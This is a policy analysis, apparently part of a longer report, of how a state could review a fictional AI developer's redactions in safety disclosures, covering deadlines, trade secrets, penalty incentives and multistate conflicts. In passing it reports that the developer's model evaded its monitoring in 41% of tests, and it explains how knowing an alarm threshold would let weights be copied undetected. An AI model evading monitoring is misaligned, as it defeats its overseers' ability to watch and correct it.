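On day 10 the unit sends Larkfield a notice that identifies each disputed passage and explains the unit's doubts. It puts the figure on a faster schedule than the other two passages, because the main question is whether the figure is already public. No existing law sets these deadlines, but a state could reasonably adopt something like them:

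| Step | Who acts | Conference result | Test method and security page |
|---|---|---|---|
| File the index, reasons and sealed text | Larkfield | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Finish screening and send notice | Review unit | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| Correct an inadequate reason | Larkfield | Not needed | Day 24 |
| Send evidence | Larkfield | Day 20 | Day 40 |
| Hold a hearing | Review unit | In writing only | Day 47 |
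| Publish a decision with reasons | Review unit | Day 27 | Day 55 |
| End of the stay, unless a court extends it | A court, if Larkfield sues | Day 42 | Day 85 |

### The conference result

The engineer told the audience that the model got past its monitoring "about four times in ten". The redacted figure is 41%. Larkfield replies on day 20 that it has never disclosed the exact number.

The unit rejects the claim on day 27. Any rival who watched the talk already knows roughly how the model performed, and Larkfield can't name anything a competitor could do with 41% but not with "about four in ten". The extra precision therefore has no commercial value.

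If the engineer had given the talk at a closed workshop where everyone had signed a confidentiality agreement, the figure could still be secret. If the talk had been about an earlier model, it wouldn't have revealed how the new one performed, and the unit would have had to decide whether the new model's performance was valuable information to rivals.

Larkfield has 15 days to go to court, half the usual period, because publishing something that is already on a conference recording can do little further harm. It decides not to sue. On day 42 the state posts the figure on its website, with a note that Larkfield had redacted it. The unit also tells the attorney general's penalty lawyers that Larkfield left the talk out of its signed reasons.

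### The test method

Testing directly whether a model can help with dangerous biology is slow and hazardous. Larkfield's researchers spent eight months finding harmless laboratory tasks on which a model's score predicts how much it would help with dangerous ones. A rival that read the two redacted paragraphs could start using the same tasks the following week.

Larkfield sends the unit its access logs, a search of published research and an account of the eight months' work. The unit's engineer and an outside biologist then read the paragraphs themselves, since calling a method proprietary doesn't make it original. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a case in which supposedly proprietary breathalyzer software turned out to be mostly general algorithms that arguably weren't a trade secret. Larkfield's choice of tasks is new, so the unit accepts that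 it is a trade secret.

But the law allows only necessary redactions, and Larkfield removed its record of how well the test works along with the tasks. Larkfield had compared the test's results with direct experiments on 12 earlier models. The test was right about 11 of them and wrongly rated the other one safe.

With its evidence, Larkfield offers a substitute disclosure saying only that it uses "a validated internal test". At the hearing, the biologist explains that nobody could judge the model's risk from this. Larkfield's second draft says that the test uses harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and reports the 11 correct results and the one mistake. It also says that the company now runs direct experiments on any model that scores close to its threshold, and states how close the new model's score was.

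The unit approves this version on day 55, because it would give an outside safety researcher much the same view of the risk as the original would. Researchers still can't judge whether the tasks cover the most worrying techniques, so the biologist publishes a short opinion on that point. Larkfield wrote and accepts the substitute, so it doesn't need the 30-day stay and publishes the text by day 60.

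This compromise works because many people have thought of using harmless tasks as stand-ins, and only Larkfield's selection of tasks is secret. If the idea itself were the secret, the substitute would have to leave it out and rely more on the accuracy figures and the biologist's opinion.

The unit also reserves the right to ask for more detail. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes "phased disclosure", in which a company releases progressively more detail if its earlier disclosures prove questionable. If outside researchers later found that Larkfield's model gave dangerous help that the company's test had missed, the unit could reopen the decision. It might then have Larkfield show the tasks to a few researchers under confidentiality agreements, on a system that prevents copying.

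### The security page

The unit's engineer reads the security page at Larkfield's offices. The page names the systems that hold the unreleased weights and gives the amount of outgoing data that triggers an alarm. Larkfield explains in its corrected reason that a thief who knew that amount could copy the weights slowly enough to stay below it. The unit agrees and leaves the whole page redacted. It doesn't ask whether the page has commercial value, since Larkfield didn't claim it as a trade secret.

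SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company approaches securing unreleased weights, so Larkfield can't leave the subject out altogether. The public version of its framework says the company limits access to the weights, monitors transfers and hires outsiders to test its defenses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which legislators cited in the findings of SB 53, takes a similar approach, concluding that companies can publish general details about the risks of their models without undermining security.

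The same report warns that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI, so a critic might argue that Larkfield's defenses shouldn't depend on secrecy. But even a well-defended company benefits if a thief has to find the alarm's limit by trial and error, and the exact limit would tell the public very little about the model's risk. The redaction comes up for review after a year, or sooner if Larkfield replaces the alarm.

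### The next model may arrive first

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the organization's index of model capabilities for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from February 2024 through June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest of those leads, at 98 days.

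In Larkfield's case, the conference result appears after six weeks, just before a typical leading model would lose the lead. The substitute for the test method appears a week and a half after that point. If Larkfield contested the decision on the method, the stay alone would last until day 85. Five more models could take the lead before the end of a nine-month procedure, which is how long EPA has to decide a petition about a chemical's name.

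These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, so some leads would be longer on a stricter count. People also keep using a model after a better one appears. A hospital that has built Larkfield's model into its software would still want to know, six months later, about a dangerous weakness in it. But a late disclosure is much less useful to a hospital choosing a model now, or to legislators deciding how to respond to the model's release.

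Litigation could add weeks. If Larkfield sued over the conference result on day 42 and the court ruled as quickly as it did in BI's case over its contract bid, the decision would come around day 68.

The safest way for a state to save time would be to require developers to file all their evidence for redacting test results on day 0, which would remove most of the wait after the notice. This would cost developers more, but only for the results they chose to redact. Shortening the stay for disputed secrets would be riskier, because the court might not have time to prevent an irreversible mistake.

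### Why over-redacting can pay

A developer deciding whether to make a redaction it can't justify might compare what it gains from secrecy with what it risks losing. A simple model is:

*Gain = V(1 − x) − xF − C*

Here *V* is the value of keeping the passage secret, *F* is the penalty if the state rejects the redaction, and *C* is the cost of preparing a justification. The chance that the state reviews and rejects the redaction is *x*, the chance of review multiplied by the chance of rejection after review.

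Suppose secrecy is worth $2 million, the penalty is $1 million (California's maximum for a violation), and a justification costs $100,000. If the unit reviews a quarter of redactions and rejects 80% of the bad ones it reads, *x* is 0.2 and a bad redaction gains the developer $1.3 million on average. If it reviews every redaction, *x* is 0.8 and the developer loses $500,000 on average. The developer breaks even when *x* is about 0.63.

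A larger penalty could make up for less review, but with *x* at 0.2, it would have to reach $7.5 million before a bad redaction became unprofitable. That is well above the maximum in any of the three states, so for a secret worth this much, the state has to review most redactions.

Several of the model's assumptions favor the state. One is that the state collects the maximum penalty every time it rejects a redaction, although current laws tie the amount to severity. If the developer paid no penalty, a bad redaction would be profitable unless *x* was above 0.95. Another assumption is that each redaction carries a separate penalty. If ten bad redactions in one document counted as a single violation, the penalty would be only about $100,000 per redaction, and at an *x* of 0.8 the developer would gain roughly $200,000 on each.

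It also leaves out embarrassment. A developer might value its reputation for honesty at more than $2 million and so behave well without a penalty. But a developer might also redact a bad test result to protect its reputation, which would increase *V*.

The most important omission is delay. The formula treats a developer that loses as if it had gained nothing from secrecy, but the passage stays secret during the review. If the developer keeps a fraction *d* of the value before publication, its gain rises by *xdV*. The table shows the average gain if publication comes on day 42, assuming that a secret loses its value evenly over its useful life:

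| Chance of review and rejection (*x*) | Ignoring delay | Secret useful for a year | Secret useful for seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $1.30m | $1.35m | $1.64m |
| 0.5 | $0.40m | $0.52m | $1.26m |
| 0.8 | −$0.50m | −$0.32m | $0.87m |

If the secret is useful for a year, a six-week procedure still deters the developer when *x* is 0.8. If it is useful only until the next leading model appears, the developer has already gotten 86% of the benefit by day 42 and gains from the bad redaction even if the unit reviews everything.

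A daily penalty would help, counted from the day the developer published the redacted document. Illinois's SB 315 includes one for a different offense. A large developer that doesn't file the required statement of its ownership and contact details can owe $1,000 a day. At that rate, 42 days of an improper redaction would cost only $42,000, so the penalty would have to be much higher to deter improper redactions. A court could also take away whatever the developer gained from the delay, though the gain is difficult to measure.

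A state should reserve these heavy penalties for claims that a developer knew, or should have known, were unfounded, such as a claim that a result was secret when its own engineer had already announced it. Larkfield's claim about its test method, by contrast, was reasonable, even though the company redacted too much. If a developer risked millions over an honest disagreement, it might publish real secrets to be safe.

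### Passages the developer never writes

Larkfield could have avoided the procedure by leaving the result out of its report without marking the omission. It would not have had to prepare a justification, and the graduate student would have had no index entry to recognize.

Suppose the state has a 10% chance of discovering an omission and forcing publication, with the same $1 million penalty. By the formula, Larkfield gains $1.7 million from the omission, ignoring delay, even if the state reviews every redaction. A good challenge procedure could therefore lead developers to write less informative documents unless the state is about as likely to catch an omission as a bad redaction.

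The main remedy is to specify what the report must contain. For every catastrophic-risk test a developer ran on a model, a law could require the report to state the test's name, purpose, result and threshold, and to identify any outside evaluator. If the developer left out a result, the state could then prove a violation without knowing the result.

Officials would still need to find out that a test existed. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. If a summary mentioned a test that the public report didn't, the unit could ask why. The office must limit access to people with a specific need to know, so the legislature should specify that the unit qualifies. Illinois's auditors could compare the public report with a developer's internal records. Employees can also report omissions.

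A developer might also comply with a decision and then drop the restored passage from its next framework. ARI warns that under SB 53 a company can abandon a commitment just by publishing an updated policy. The company must justify a material change, but a law could also require it to keep information the unit restored for as long as that information remains accurate and relevant.

Under these rules, a developer could still decide not to run a test because it expects a bad result, and a right to contest redactions would not remedy that.

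### Hundreds of claims at once

Larkfield made three claims. If it had made 400, a unit with three employees couldn't have held hearings on them all within two months. If the unit had time to examine 40, the chance of review would be 10%, *x* would fall to 0.08, and each bad redaction worth $2 million would gain the developer almost $1.7 million.

The cost of justification limits this tactic. At $100,000 each, 400 proper justifications would cost $40 million, and few of the passages would be worth that expense. The tactic is attractive only if the unit accepts boilerplate justifications, so the initial screening is the best defense. At 15 minutes per claim, screening 400 claims takes 100 hours, which two lawyers could just about manage in the ten days. The unit would reject claims with no specific facts and spend its hearings on the rest, starting with redacted test results.

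If the unit still had too many claims to review, it could take a random sample. If half the sample failed, the developer would have ten business days to justify all its remaining redactions again or restore the passages. The state could also fairly charge a developer for reviewing the claims it loses. Illinois divides the cost of administering its law among large developers, and if a state paid for redaction reviews that way, Larkfield's competitors would have to help pay to review Larkfield's 400 claims.

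### An attorney general who does nothing

The review unit might never open, or the attorney general might tell it not to challenge large employers. ARI expects that without strong outside verification, the state will enforce SB 53 only in "fairly egregious cases". Someone who hadn't read the redacted text would rarely see its redaction as egregious.

A deadline for the attorney general helps only if missing it has a consequence. If the deadline passed without a decision, the law could let any member of the public ask a court to order the unit to decide. The court wouldn't have to judge the redaction itself, so the case could be short. This would be better than letting the redaction stand, which would favor the developer, or publishing the passage automatically, which could destroy a valid trade secret just because officials were slow.

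The legislature could also give a second body the power to begin a review. In New York, the obvious candidate is the new office in the Department of Financial Services. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that this office, rather than the attorney general, receives developers' safety reports, but New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lists this only as a requirement the office "may consider". The office would still depend on the attorney general to sue a developer that ignored its findings.

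Publishing the number of redactions filed, reviewed and rejected would at least show when an attorney general isn't acting on them. From 2027, California's attorney general must give the legislature and governor an annual summary of employee reports under SB 53, and the legislature could require that summary to include these numbers. None of this guarantees careful review, since an attorney general determined to approve every redaction could do so on time and in writing. An outside researcher with a right to appeal could then ask a court to review the decision.

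### Different rulings in different states

Larkfield has to satisfy New York as well as California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert, says that New York's final law aligns some key definitions with California's but that other provisions are "a marked departure". New York requires a framework to describe its subjects "in detail", so its officials might reject the substitute that California approved and ask for more information about how Larkfield chose its tasks. A company can't publish information for New Yorkers alone, so the ruling that required the most disclosure would determine what everyone could read.

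States can reduce such conflicts by sharing evidence. California and New York could appoint the same biologist, hold one hearing under a common confidentiality order, and accept each other's factual findings, such as whether the tasks were already public. Each state would still apply its own law to those facts.

Illinois has a partial model for this. Its law directs the state's emergency management agency to designate equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, which a developer can then follow instead of the state's own. A similar provision could let a developer rely on another state's redaction decision where the two laws set the same standard, but it wouldn't settle a disagreement over New York's stricter wording. Only a binding agreement between the states or an act of Congress could guarantee that the states reach the same decision, and either could easily weaken New York's rule.

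### One release ends secrecy everywhere

If California wrongly publishes Larkfield's test method, rivals in every state can read it, and a later ruling for Larkfield in New York won't make it secret again. To keep the method secret, the company has to win in every state that reviews the passage.

Suppose that three states each have a 10% chance of wrongly publishing the same valid secret. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one state would publish it would be about 27%. The real chance should be lower, because the states would look at much of the same evidence and tend to agree, but it would still be higher than 10%.

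On the day of its decision, a state should notify any other state that is reviewing the same passage. If another state has upheld the redaction on the same facts, the developer should be able to use that ruling to ask a court for a longer stay. The court should be free to refuse, because otherwise the most lenient state could delay publication everywhere. No remedy can restore the secret after publication. Larkfield could seek compensation from California for taking its property, but its competitors would keep what they had learned.

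The same rule can benefit the public when the first state decides correctly. Once California has published the 41% figure, Larkfield can't defend redacting it in New York or Illinois, even if officials there have never reviewed a claim. One active attorney general could therefore make up for inactive ones elsewhere, at least for documents that developers publish in all three states.
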